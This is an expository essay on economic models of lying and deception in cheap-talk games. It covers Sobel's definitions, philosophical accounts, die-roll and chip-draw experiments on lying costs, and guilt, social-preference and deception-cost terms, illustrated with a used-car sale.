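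A bluff in poker can deceive without being a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning in words. A sensible opponent knows that some large bets come from weak hands and may still fold to one.

An equilibrium can also be free of deception, either because the listener learns the exact state, as the employers do from the inflated letters, or because he responds to every message in the same way, as in a babbling equilibrium.

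Some people would rather judge deception by comparing the listener's beliefs with what he thought before he heard anything. On this view, the seller of a worn car who says "it's good or worn" hasn't deceived a buyer who believes her, because he knows more than he did. Sobel says she has deceived him if he would also have believed "it's worn". He rejects the alternative view because it can count a sender as deceptive when her message changed nothing, and because under it, in some situations outside equilibrium, the sender can't avoid deceiving.

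### When deception must do harm

The hiker benefited from a deceptive leaflet. Sobel proves that a listener who acts optimally on his beliefs can't benefit from a message that is strongly deceptive and changes his best action. The better message would have put more weight on the truth and kept his other beliefs in the same proportions, and an action chosen on those beliefs can't give him a lower payoff in the true state. The theorem doesn't apply to the hiker's leaflet because it is deceptive only in the weaker sense.

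The car sale has two states, so any deception that changes the buyer's best decision also loses him money. A cost based on the buyer's beliefs and a cost based on his money would then both apply to the same lie. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs more states, or a deception too small to change what the buyer does.

Sobel has a narrower result for the weaker notion. It applies when the listener gains only if his action matches the state exactly. If a message deceives such a listener, some other message would have served him at least as well. The hiker does not meet this condition, because packing 2.5 litres is better than packing 3.

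Sobel has since extended this idea. *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (UC Irvine, 2024), the announcement of a talk he was to give, describes a family of definitions of deception. Each definition has a corresponding class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive if and only if it does harm. So a modeller who wants deception to imply harm has to specify the listener's preferences.

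When sender and listener have identical payoffs, no message in equilibrium harms the listener, because the sender would have chosen a better one for her own sake. At the other extreme, every lie does harm if the listener believes everything he hears and every lie is strongly deceptive and changes his best action, as with the trusting buyer of a bad car.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, some equilibrium messages harm the listener in some states, but he still does better on average by hearing them than by learning nothing.

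### The definition leaves the cost open

Sobel's article defines a lie without reference to the listener, but he allows that lying may be costly in itself and that the cost may depend on how the lie affects others. Drawing on earlier experiments, he suggests that it may also depend on whether there is an audience and whether other people lie in similar situations. He concedes that lies can't be classified neatly by their words alone once costs are considered, and he leaves the form of the cost to empirical work. He specified a cost function separately, in a 2018 paper with Uri Gneezy and Agne Kajackaite.

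The definition lets the modeller write down an unconditional cost, attached to the lie alone. It works equally well in the formula that multiplies the lie by the harm.

### Definitions that require an intention to deceive

Many philosophers would object that Sobel's definition leaves out the liar's purpose. According to Mahon, the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Harry Frankfurt adds a fifth condition, under which someone who falsely says he has no change in his pocket is lying only if he also wants his listener to think that he believes what he says.

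Requiring an intention to deceive would affect whether the car seller's false "good" counts as a lie. Mahon points out that a lie remains a lie if nobody believes it, because the definition requires only the intention. But a seller who is certain that the buyer ignores her can hardly intend to convince him, so her statement would not count as a lie. The unconditional cost would then be zero, and the two cost formulas would give the same answer in a case where they are supposed to differ. If she thinks she has a one in five chance of being believed, she can still intend to deceive, and the formulas give different answers again.

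Other philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells the dean that he didn't. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but the dean punishes only those who confess. It is hard to deny that the student is lying, and his lie benefits him even though it fools nobody. Carson instead requires that the speaker warrant the statement, meaning guarantee that it is true. Two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their final price, and know this about each other, give no such guarantee and so don't lie. On this view, as on Wood's reading of Kant, a false message in a laboratory game may not be a lie. Sobel's definition counts both the student and the negotiators as liars.

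His definition is practical for a modeller because it depends only on the message, its accepted meaning and the sender's information, not on the sender's intentions. However, the cases it counts as lies may not be the same ones that make people uncomfortable.

### What ordinary speakers call a lie

In 1981, Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie, as the word is used in English, has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent, and asked people whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. They converted the answers into a score from 1 to 7. A Japanese blog on the history of English, hellog〜英語史ブログ, quotes their conclusion in *#2684. 「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016). In nineteen pairs of stories, one story had all the elements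 of the other and at least one more. Most people gave the story with more elements the higher score in every pair, and eighteen of the results were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity.

Sobel takes this as support because his definition also depends on the speaker's belief. The support is only partial, since intention came second and his definition leaves it out. Respondents also treated lying as a matter of degree, while under his definition a statement either is a lie or is not. If people's discomfort depends on what they ordinarily call a lie, they may feel less of it when they have no hope of deceiving anyone. An experimenter could then mistake sensitivity to what counts as a lie for a consequence-based cost.

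The ranking also varies between languages. Hardin (2010), in *The Spanish notion of Lie*, found the same elements in a different order among Spanish speakers in Ecuador. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, analysed 102 responses to the stories from Indonesian speakers. Actual falsity seemed to matter most to them, and belief hardly at all. The story of a nurse who mixes up two patients' charts and gives a doctor the wrong answer scored 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 in American, Arab and Hungarian samples. But some respondents thought the nurse was pretending to know the answer, so they may have read the story as one about bluffing.

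In most laboratory games the sender knows the state for certain, so it makes little difference whether a lie is defined as a statement the sender believes is false or one that is actually false. The definition would matter in a game where the sender could be wrong about the state.

### Where the definition goes wrong in practice

Sobel accepts that ironic statements are typically lies under his definition. A model with an unconditional cost of lying would therefore apply it to someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm, which is absurd. The remedy is to interpret the words by their accepted meaning in that setting, including the tone. Polite formulas need the same treatment. Mahon regards a servant who says "Madam is not at home" as speaking in code when the visitor understands that she doesn't want company.

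Sobel's messages pick out exact sets of states, but everyday words are often too vague to do so. If "runs well" covers good cars and excludes bad ones, the modeller still has to decide whether it covers worn ones. A seller who thinks it does will feel no lying cost when saying it of a worn car, whatever the modeller has decided. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having people report numbers, but the list of possible states still matters. Sobel asks whether it is a lie to claim a score of 51 on an exam marked out of 50. The claim is a lie if the model includes 51 among the states, and otherwise it has no meaning in the model.

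Defining lies about probabilities requires a larger state space. A forecaster who has good grounds to put the chance of rain at 95 per cent but announces 5 per cent seems to be lying, though neither rain nor sunshine would prove it. Sobel therefore treats the forecaster's probability as the state and gives each possible probability its own message. Without such messages, an expert who is nearly sure of something may have to choose between overstating it and saying nothing useful, and both the expert and the listener may prefer the overstatement. Bertomeu and Cheynel also model a gap between what a speaker knows and what the language lets her report. In one example, a job applicant knows her true ability, but a truthful résumé has to report her grades and degrees, which reflect it imperfectly. If she adjusts the résumé to reflect her ability more closely, she is lying relative to the language.

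Silence isn't a lie under either Sobel's definition or the traditional one, unless people have agreed on what it means. For example, a California court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Silence can still be deceptive if the sender could have said something that brought the listener closer to the truth. A car seller who says nothing about the brakes therefore avoids a cost of lying but may still bear a cost of deceiving.

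A message can be true or false only if it has an accepted meaning, and the payoffs of a cheap-talk game don't determine one. Suppose that the owners of good cars all said "bad", the owners of bad cars all said "good", and buyers understood perfectly. The same cars would be sold as if everyone were honest, but every seller would be lying. Sobel shows that whenever communication affects what the listener does in such a game, some relabelling of the messages produces the same outcome but involves lying. The modeller therefore has to specify what the messages mean before solving the game.

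An experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) shows that the wording of a report affects behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Two workers, each privately a beginner or an expert, sent reports that determined their tasks and pay. A third participant, who made no choices, earned more when the reports matched the workers' real types. Some workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others chose between "Option A" and "Option B". The explicit wording moved play towards truthful reports. The third participant lost the same amount from a misreport in both versions, so concern about that loss can't by itself explain the difference. In the simplest version of the game, however, a beginner's own pay was the same whichever report he sent, and claiming to be an expert could only help his co-worker. If he cared little about his co-worker's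 pay, a very slight aversion to lying would have been enough to make him tell the truth.

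## Choosing the form of the cost of a false statement

The car seller has only one lie available, so it doesn't matter whether her cost of 0.4 is flat or depends on how far her statement is from the truth. The form matters once a person can choose between small and big lies. The standard task for studying that choice comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. Reports of one to five earn that many Swiss francs, and a six earns nothing, so a six can be treated as a zero. No listener acts on the report, so there is little to model besides the cost of the false statement.

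### The candidates

Let *x* be the number a participant rolled and *y* the number she reports, which is also her pay. The simplest candidate is the fixed cost from the car sale:

*y − c × lie*

A report *y* is a lie if it differs from the roll *x*. Since every lie costs a participant the same amount, *c*, she may as well report a five, which pays the most, if she lies at all. If her *c* is 2, she lies after rolling a two, because she gains 3, but not after rolling a four, when she would gain only 1.

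The cost can also grow with the size of the lie, as it does in Navin Kartik's 2009 model of strategic communication. One version is

*y − a × (y − x)²*

With *a* equal to 2/9, overstating the roll by two gains 2 and costs about 0.9, which leaves 1.1. Overstating it by three gains 3 and costs 2, which leaves 1. So she overstates it by two. This result depends on squaring the size of the lie. If the cost were proportional to the size of the lie, she would report a five whenever the cost per step was below one franc and tell the truth whenever it was above.

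People presumably differ in how much they mind lying, so *c* or *a* can vary from person to person, from zero for someone who always reports a five to infinity for someone who never lies. Any of the other forms can include this variation, which lets a model produce both honest people and liars in the same experiment.

The last candidate is a reputational cost:

*y − b × (probability that an observer thinks the report is a lie)*

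The observer sees *y* but not *x*. An honest report of five can now carry a cost, because it looks suspicious, while a lie that nobody would suspect carries none. The cost also depends on how many other people lie, because a five looks more suspicious when lying is common. The modeller therefore has to solve for an equilibrium, even though each participant rolls the die alone.

### Three meanings of a "big" lie

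*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) distinguishes three possible meanings of the size of a lie: the distance between the true outcome and the report, the money gained by lying, and how likely the reported outcome was beforehand. In the third sense, claiming an unlikely outcome is a bigger lie than claiming a likely one.

An experiment with an ordinary die can't separate the distance between the true and reported numbers, the money gained and the likelihood of the reported number, because each extra step is worth one more franc and every number is equally likely. Changing the pay separates distance from money. In one version of their experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid 4.90 francs for a four, so reporting a four as a five was still a lie of one step but gained only 0.10 francs. To isolate likelihood, an experimenter can have participants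 draw from an envelope of chips marked 4 or 10, the pay in pounds, and vary the share of 10s. A participant who draws a 4 and reports a 10 always gains £6, but her claim is much more surprising if only one chip in ten is a 10 than if most are.

Measuring the size of a lie by distance or by money gained can lead to opposite predictions about the effect of higher pay. With the squared cost again and *a* equal to 2/9, suppose the pay per step doubles. If the cost depends on the money gained, as in an example from Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), the best lie shrinks from two steps to one, because doubling the money quadruples the cost of each lie. If the cost depends on distance, the best lie grows from two steps to four or five, because the reward for each lie doubles while its cost stays the same. A modeller who writes only that the cost "increases in the size of the lie" therefore leaves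 open whether higher pay should make people lie more or less.

The likelihood measure belongs with the reputational cost, because an observer's suspicion would depend directly on how many 10s were in the envelope. There is no obvious reason why a private dislike of saying false things would depend on that number.

### Counting liars without catching any

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran their task between 2004 and 2007, mostly with students in Zurich, at the end of other people's experiments. They told participants that the die would settle their pay for filling in a questionnaire. Participants could roll as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but everyone knows what a large group of honest people would report. These are the reports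 of the 389 people who took part in the basic version for the first time:

| Reported pay (francs) | If everyone were honest | Actual reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% |

About a sixth of the participants, 16.7 per cent, should have rolled a five, but 35 per cent reported one. Even if everyone who rolled a five said so, 35.0 − 16.7 = 18.3 per cent of all participants must have reported a five falsely, so more than half of the reported fives were lies. Chance does not plausibly explain the excess, because a group this size should roll about 65 fives, give or take about 7, and 136 were reported.

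The same subtraction for the fours gives another 10.6 per cent. Nobody reported both numbers, so the two groups don't overlap and at least 29 per cent of participants lied. The true share may well be higher, because some lies cancel out in the totals. If one person with a zero reports a two and another with a two reports a five, the number of reported twos doesn't change.

More people would lie to report a five than actually did, because some of those prepared to report a five regardless of their roll happened to roll one. If the 18.3 per cent who lied are five-sixths of this group, the whole group is 22 per cent. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also assume that nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so everyone who reported a zero was honest. Since honest people roll a zero one time in six, they make up at most 6 × 6.4, or about 39 per cent. That leaves roughly four people in ten who are neither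 reliably honest nor prepared to report a five regardless of their roll.

### Too many fours

A fixed cost of lying that varies between people fits most of the table. Under this model, anyone who lies reports a five, so every report below five is true. The people who reported a zero are then those who rolled a zero and would not lie for 5 francs, and they make up 6 × 6.4 = 39 per cent of everyone who rolled a zero. By the same calculation, 43 per cent would not lie for 4 francs, 69 per cent for 3, and 76 per cent for 2. These percentages rise as the gain from lying falls, as the model predicts. But the same calculation for the fours gives 163 per cent, which is impossible, so some people who rolled less than a four must have lied by reporting a four.

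Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi point out that a cost that grows with the money gained doesn't by itself explain why so many people report a four. If each further franc adds less to the cost than the one before, liars report five. If each franc adds more, a given person overstates every roll by the same amount, up to the maximum of five. Some liars then report four after a lower roll, but liars who roll a four report five, so the share of fours never exceeds a sixth. From this and their other results, they conclude that people may report four to protect a favourable image of themselves.

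Their argument doesn't cover a cost that combines a fixed part with a part that grows with the size of the lie. Suppose any lie costs 0.8, plus 0.25 times the square of its size. A lie of one step gains 1 and costs 1.05, a lie of two steps gains 2 and costs 1.80, and a lie of three steps gains 3 and costs 3.05, so only a lie of two steps is worth telling. Someone who rolled a two reports a four. Someone who rolled a four can't go two steps higher, so she reports truthfully. A group of such people would report a four twice as often as honest people do, even though none of them cares how they look. Abeler and colleagues prove a more general version of this with the same combination of costs. The excess of fours therefore rules out the simplest lying costs but doesn't establish that reputation matters.

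Modesty is another possible reason for reporting a four instead of a five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had 34 people choose a payment from zero to five francs, with no die roll to lie about. Twenty-nine took five francs, four took four francs and one took one franc. Some people who reported a four in the main experiment may also have wanted to avoid appearing greedy.

There is also some evidence that a liar who stopped at four would have aroused little suspicion among people new to the task. The researchers paid another group to guess what earlier participants had reported. Of the 41 newcomers who guessed, 25 expected less than a sixth of the reports to be fours. People who had taken part before were more suspicious, and about two-thirds expected fours to be over-reported.

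The version that paid 4.90 francs for a four should help here, because a liar who cares about looking honest, or about the money gained, has little reason to report a five instead. Fives made up 32 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent in the ordinary version run alongside it, and fours made up 30 per cent, compared with 24. This shift from fives to fours is in the expected direction, but with about 125 people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

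### Honesty without any dislike of lying

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg take the reputational idea as far as it will go. The people in their model don't mind lying or cheating at all. They mind only how much an observer *thinks* they have cheated:

*y − θ × (amount by which the observer expects that the report was inflated)*

This version replaces the probability of a lie in the earlier formula with the expected amount of cheating. The true roll *x* doesn't appear in it, so someone who rolled a zero gets the same utility from each report as someone who rolled a five.

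If θ is above 2, such people would not all report a five. If they did, the observer would learn nothing from a five and would expect it to contain 2.5 francs of cheating on average. The cost would then be more than the 5 francs are worth, and it would be better to report a zero, which nobody can reach by cheating. They would not all report honestly either, because the observer would then trust every report and everyone would switch to five.

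Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg describe the remaining possibility, a mixed equilibrium in which nobody understates the roll and each report attracts just enough suspicion to cancel its pay. With θ equal to 3, a person who rolled less than a five reports a five a quarter of the time. The observer then expects a reported five to contain 1.67 francs of cheating, which, multiplied by θ, offsets the 5 francs paid for the report. Their other formulas give 37.5 per cent fives and 26.8 per cent fours, close to the 35.0 and 27.2 per cent in Zurich. About half of all reports in the model are true, although the people in it are identical and have no intrinsic reason to tell the truth.

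I think the fit is less impressive than it looks.

The people in this equilibrium are indifferent between all six reports, so they have no incentive to choose the mixture that makes the observer's beliefs correct. The same preferences also allow very different equilibria, including one in which everybody reports a zero, even those who rolled a five, because the observer would treat any other report as cheating. Even the best-fitting equilibrium predicts fewer than 2 per cent zeros, compared with the actual 6.4 per cent.

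People may sometimes report less than they rolled. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg mention a very small 2013 die-roll study by Verena Utikal and Urs Fischbacher in which the participants were nuns, and none of them reported either of the two best-paid numbers.

A more direct problem is that most participants don't take all the money even when no observer can identify them. In another version of the Zurich experiment, each participant took an envelope containing five one-franc coins and was supposed to keep what the die entitled her to and seal the rest in a second envelope. Half of them left the second envelope on their desk, where the experimenter could match it to a person. The others dropped it in a box by the door. If only an observer's opinion kept people honest, everyone who used the box should have kept all five francs. Only 33 per cent did, about the same as the 29 per cent among those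 who left the envelope on their desk.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that people may imagine an observer even when no one is watching, and avoid behaviour from which someone *could* have inferred cheating. They also cite an experiment in which anonymity did increase the most profitable lies. The first reply may be psychologically accurate, but it takes away one of the model's clearest predictions. It is also strange to assume a purely internal observer, because she is the person who rolled the die and would have to forget the number.

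### Tests that separate the costs

Abeler and colleagues tried to choose between the explanations systematically. To compare dice, coins and urns in their pooled data, they converted every report to a scale on which −1 is the lowest-paid report, 0 is what honest people would earn on average, and +1 is the highest-paid report. The average across 429 treatments was 0.234. If the highest-paid report earns a dollar and the lowest earns nothing, honest people would average 50 cents, people who always gave the highest-paid report would earn a dollar, and the observed average corresponds to about 62 cents.

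The pooled data alone rule out the model in which people are purely selfish. They also rule out the model in which people care only about the probability that others think they lied, because it often predicts that everyone will make the same report, which never happens. (Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model avoids this problem by making different assumptions about how people vary.) Eleven models remain, and some are not about lying itself. These include one in which people dislike unequal pay and one based on guilt aversion, the dislike of giving others less than one believes they expected.

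Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with about 1,600 students in Nottingham and Oxford. In one, which used the envelope of chips, 5 of the 50 chips were marked 10 and the rest 4 for 146 students, while 30 were marked 10 for another 328. About 131 people in each group should have drawn a 4, but only 80 in the first group and 43 in the second reported one. Assuming that nobody who drew a 10 reported a 4, about 39 per cent of those who drew a 4 lied when 10s were rare, and 67 per cent when they were common.

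This result is a serious problem for any cost that depends only on what a person drew and what she said, whether it is fixed, growing or different for everyone. The lie and its £6 gain stayed the same, but how easily a false 10 could go unnoticed among the true ones changed. But other motives could produce the same result. For instance, someone who dislikes earning less than others has more reason to claim a 10 when most people have one.

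A second experiment therefore changed what people believed others had reported. The researchers asked students to imagine outcomes of the experiment in which few or many people had reported a 10, and then to guess the real figure. The average guess was 41 per cent among students who imagined few and 62 per cent among those who imagined many. When the students then drew chips themselves, 55 per cent of the first group reported a 10 and 49 per cent of the second. If people lied more because they thought others did, the second group should have reported more 10s. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of less than about 15 percentage points, so a weak tendency to lie more when others are believed to lie remains possible.

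In the third comparison, students drew a number from 1 to 10, either by hand from an envelope, so that nobody else could ever know it, or on a computer that recorded it. Those who used the computer paid themselves from ten £1 coins on the desk. The researchers could later compare the coins missing from each desk with the number drawn there, but they didn't know who had sat at it. Students reported much lower numbers when the computer recorded the draw. Nobody in that group took less than the number they had drawn, and about 60 per cent of those who lied took all ten pounds.

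This result can be reconciled with the Zurich envelopes, where anonymity made no difference. In Zurich nobody could know whether a particular report was false, with or without the box, whereas in Nottingham the researchers could tell that a report was false, but not who had made it. People may care less about being named than about leaving behind a lie that somebody will recognise. The two Nottingham groups also differed in how they drew their numbers and collected their money, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

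About 40 per cent of the liars took less than the full ten pounds, which is hard to explain by reputation alone. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg note that if the observer sees both the roll and the report, a person in their model behaves as if she had a cost proportional to the money gained by cheating. She should then either tell the truth or take the full amount.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel reached similar conclusions with similar tests. Their participants drew a number and received money according to what they reported. The most common lie was the largest one, but some people lied only partially. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't check the draw and when the highest outcome was less likely. Both results suggest that many people lie partially to hide that they are lying, which they can't do if the experimenter knows what they drew.

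Only two of the eleven models in Abeler and colleagues' study passed all the tests. Both combine an intrinsic cost of lying with a concern for reputation. In one, people dislike being thought to have lied in this particular report. In the other, they want to be seen as the kind of person who finds lying costly. The model with only a lying cost failed two tests, because it predicts that neither the mix of chips nor whether the draw is recorded should affect what people report. The models of guilt aversion, unequal pay and conformity also failed, at least for a task in which no other player receives the report.

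### How the combined cost works

Abeler and colleagues give a simple version of the first surviving model for an ordinary die that pays 1 to 6:

*y − 3 × lie − b × (share of reports of y that are lies)*

Everyone has the same fixed cost of 3, and *b* is spread evenly across people from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, about 37 per cent of reported sixes and 15 per cent of reported fives are false, and all reports of lower numbers are true.

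A participant who rolls a one gets 1 for reporting it. Reporting a six gives her 6 − 3 − 0.37*b*, and reporting a five gives her 5 − 3 − 0.15*b*. If her *b* is below about 4.5, she reports a six. Between 4.5 and 6.7, she prefers the five, which pays less but looks more honest. Above 6.7, she tells the truth. Of the people who roll a one, about 38 per cent report a six, 18 per cent a five and 44 per cent a one. Those who roll a two have less to gain, so fewer of them lie, and those who roll a three or more never lie, because they could gain at most 3.

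Adding this up gives 7, 13, 17, 17, 20 and 27 per cent for reports of one to six, which is close to the average in the pooled experiments. The fixed cost explains why people with decent rolls report them truthfully, and the reputational cost explains why some liars report five instead of six. The model fits the chip results less well. When 10s are rare, it predicts that at least 68 per cent of people will report the low number, but only 55 per cent did. It also has a second equilibrium for that case, in which about eight in ten of the people who draw the high number report the low one, which is hard to believe.

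### What happens when lying pays more

In the pooled data, larger potential gains barely changed what people reported, although a fixed cost of a few dollars should stop mattering once a lie earns fifty. On a scale from −1 to +1, an extra dollar changed the average report by −0.005 when Abeler and colleagues compared different studies, and by +0.003 when they compared treatments within the same study. Tripling the pay in Zurich didn't increase lying either. The share of fives was 33 per cent with high pay and 39 per cent with normal pay.

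One explanation for why larger payments have little effect on lying is that people have either almost no lying cost or a very large one, so few would change their minds for more money. That doesn't fit well with experiments in which participants report many coin tosses. Abeler and colleagues find that fewer than one in twenty participants always claim the winning side, so people with almost no cost of any kind must be rare. Another explanation is that the cost rises in proportion to the payments. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model has this property because it measures perceived cheating in money, so multiplying every payment by the same factor leaves the equilibria unchanged.

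In the combined model, if the die paid 10 to 60 and the costs stayed at 3 and 12, a participant who rolled the lowest number could gain 50 by lying and would lose at most 15, so almost everyone would lie. A modeller therefore can't carry these amounts from one game to another. The costs have to grow with the stakes, and a model of the car sale that used them unchanged could be badly wrong.

Stakes may affect lying more than ordinary die-roll experiments suggest. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) compared an ordinary die-roll task with one in which participants thought of a number, rolled the die, and said whether the two matched. Higher pay increased lying only in the second task. A hidden camera could expose a false report of a roll, but nobody can check what number a person had in mind. If participants worry even slightly about exposure, and more so when more money is involved, that worry could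 cancel out the extra temptation in the ordinary task. Part of what looks like a lying cost in die-roll experiments would then be fear of exposure.

### The experimenter's money

Falsely reporting a five in the Zurich experiment still cost the researchers up to five francs. A participant who felt bad about costing them money would behave much like one who disliked making a false statement.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by giving whatever remained of the five francs to another participant. They had in mind Gneezy's 2005 finding that people consider the consequences of a lie. The share of participants reporting a five hardly changed, from 27.5 to 26.9 per cent, while fours fell from 40 to 26 per cent and threes rose from 9 to 17 per cent. With about 80 people in each group, the overall change was not statistically significant, though the shift from fours to threes may reflect some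 restraint for the other person's sake. Together with similar studies in the pooled data, this result suggests that most of the honesty in these tasks doesn't depend on who loses the money.

The tasks also force people to report a number. They can't keep quiet, give a vague answer or say something true but misleading, as a car seller could. In Zurich, the other participant lost money when someone lied, but he had no decision to make, so the lie couldn't lead him to make a bad decision.

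## Writing the consequences for others into the payoff

When a listener acts on what he hears, a sender can have reasons for honesty that have little to do with her words. The car seller might hate to see the buyer lose money, to disappoint him, or to leave him with a false belief. Any of these motives would stop her from calling a bad car "good" to a trusting buyer, and each needs a different term in her payoff.

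### The buyer's money

The simplest term ignores messages altogether:

*sale + w × (buyer's payoff)*

Economists call this a social preference. The weight *w* is the value the sender places on a unit of the buyer's money, measured in units of her own. At 0 she cares only about her own money, at 1 she counts both equally, and below 0 she is spiteful. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, calls a positive weight empathy and a negative one antipathy, and mostly keeps the weight small so that it works as a tie-breaker. In other versions, the sender cares about the difference between the two payoffs. If she strongly dislikes earning less than the listener, she may lie to stop him from coming out ahead.

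A seller with a positive *w* would mind the buyer's loss just as much if he bought the bad car without asking her anything.

The harm-based cost from the first car sale is narrower, because it applies only when she lies. In full, Pei's version is

*c × lie × [max u(θ, β(m′)) − u(θ, β(m))]*

where *u* is the buyer's payoff, θ the true state, *m* the message she sends and β(*m*) the reaction she expects to it. The maximum is over every message *m′* that she could have sent, so the square brackets contain the harm. Because β is her own expectation, a seller who thinks the buyer will believe her bears the cost even if he then walks away.

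The message that leaves the buyer best off may be a lie. Suppose he would get 0 from the truth, 0.5 from one lie and 0.8 from another. A seller who tells the first lie leaves him better off than an honest seller would, but the formula counts a harm of 0.3 because it compares his payoff with the 0.8 he could have had. This can't happen in Pei's model, which has only two messages, but it can in a model with more. Measuring harm against the buyer's payoff from the true message would avoid this problem.

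### The buyer's expectations

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg published a theory of "simple guilt" in 2007, in which people suffer when someone else gets less than he was counting on. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, apply it to a sender and a listener. For the car seller it becomes

*sale − g × max(0, payoff the buyer expected − payoff he gets)*

The expected payoff is the average payoff the buyer anticipates before anyone speaks. A trusting buyer who thinks one car in four is good expects to gain 1 a quarter of the time and to walk away with 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. If the seller tricks him into buying a bad car, he gets −1 and his disappointment is 1.25. If the seller admits the car is bad, the buyer walks away with 0 and his disappointment is 0.25. If the buyer does better than he expected, the seller's guilt is zero, and the seller gets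 no extra satisfaction.

Guilt can vanish when the listener expects a lie. Battigalli and colleagues cite the poker professional Phil Hellmuth, who told an opponent after a hand that he had held a ten and a jack when he had held a ten and a six. Hellmuth writes that he never lies outside poker. On their account, he felt no remorse because the opponent probably expected a lie and so wasn't counting on the truth. They suggest that the same may partly explain routine lies in used car sales. Someone who lies freely at the card table but is otherwise scrupulous is hard to explain with an unconditional cost of lying, unless the modeller follows Carson in holding that poker players don't vouch for what they say between hands.

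The seller's choice also depends on when the modeller measures the buyer's expectation. Once a trusting buyer hears "good", he expects 1, so a bad car disappoints him by 2 instead of 1.25. With *g* at 0.6 and the initial expectation, the seller gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 from lying and −0.15 from honesty, so she lies. With the later expectation, she gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 from lying and 0 from honesty, so she tells the truth. Battigalli and colleagues use the initial expectation, as do the calculations below, but the later one seems at least as natural when the seller's own words raised the buyer's hopes.

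### The buyer's beliefs

A deception cost depends on what the buyer believes, whether or not he loses by it:

*sale − d × gap*

The gap is the distance between the buyer's belief after the message and the seller's own. If the seller knows the state, a convenient measure is the total probability the buyer assigns to false states. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the listener instead estimates a number, such as the value of a company. The cost in their model is *e*/2 times the square of the difference between his estimate and the sender's, so doubling the difference quadruples the cost.

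In *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023), the sender's cost is proportional to the distance between the belief the listener forms and the belief he would have formed from the message he expected her to send in that state. Suppose every seller calls every car "good" and every buyer knows it. A buyer who hears "good" still thinks there is a one in four chance that the car is good. If the car is bad, his belief is 0.25 away from the truth, but the seller has sent the message he expected, so by Eilat and Neeman's definition she hasn't deceived him and bears no cost.

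Messages in their model have no literal meaning, so the model can't include an unconditional cost of making a false statement. They defend this choice with an example in which Alice, standing outdoors with Bob at midday, tells him it is midnight. Bob isn't fooled, and they hold that dishonesty has a cost for the speaker only if it distorts beliefs.

### One seller in four situations

The cases below make these terms easier to compare. In each, the seller chooses between two messages and knows how the buyer will react.

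- A trusted lie. The car is bad. If she says "good", the buyer believes her, buys and loses 1. If she says "bad", he walks away.
- An ignored lie. The car is bad, but the buyer ignores whatever she says and walks away. He expected to end up with 0.
- A helpful lie. The car is worn, but it would suit this buyer and be worth 0.5 to him. He trusts her but wrongly thinks that any worn car would lose him money. If she says "good", he buys. If she says "worn", he walks away.
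- A misleading truth. The car is bad, and the buyer is convinced that sellers always say the opposite of what they know. If she says "bad", he takes the car to be good, buys it and loses 1. If she says "good", he walks away.

In every case except the ignored lie, the buyer expected 0.25 before the conversation. At the weight of 0.4 used earlier, the seller would tell the trusted lie under every formula. The table therefore sets every weight to 1.2, which is enough to keep her honest with a trusting buyer. Each cell gives her payoff from the message in the column heading, her payoff from the other message, and whether she sends the one in the heading.

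| Term in the payoff | Trusted lie | Ignored lie | Helpful lie | Misleading truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cost | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 against 0. No | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 against 0. No | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 against 0. No | 1 against 0 − 1.2 = −1.2. Yes |
| Social preferences | 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No | 0 against 0. Tie | 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.6 against 0. Yes | 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No |
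| Harm-based cost | 1 − 1.2 × 1 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No | 0 − 1.2 × 1 × 0 = 0 against 0. Tie | 1 − 1.2 × 1 × 0 = 1 against 0. Yes | 1 − 1.2 × 0 × 1 = 1 against 0. Yes |
| Guilt | 1 − 1.2 × 1.25 = −0.5 against 0 − 1.2 × 0.25 = −0.3. No | 0 against 0. Tie | 1 − 1.2 × 0 = 1 against 0 − 1.2 × 0.25 = −0.3. Yes | 1 − 1.2 × 1.25 = −0.5 against 0 − 1.2 × 0.25 = −0.3. No |
| Deception cost | 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No | 0 − 1.2 × 0.25 = −0.3 against −0.3. Tie | 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No | 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2 against 0. No |

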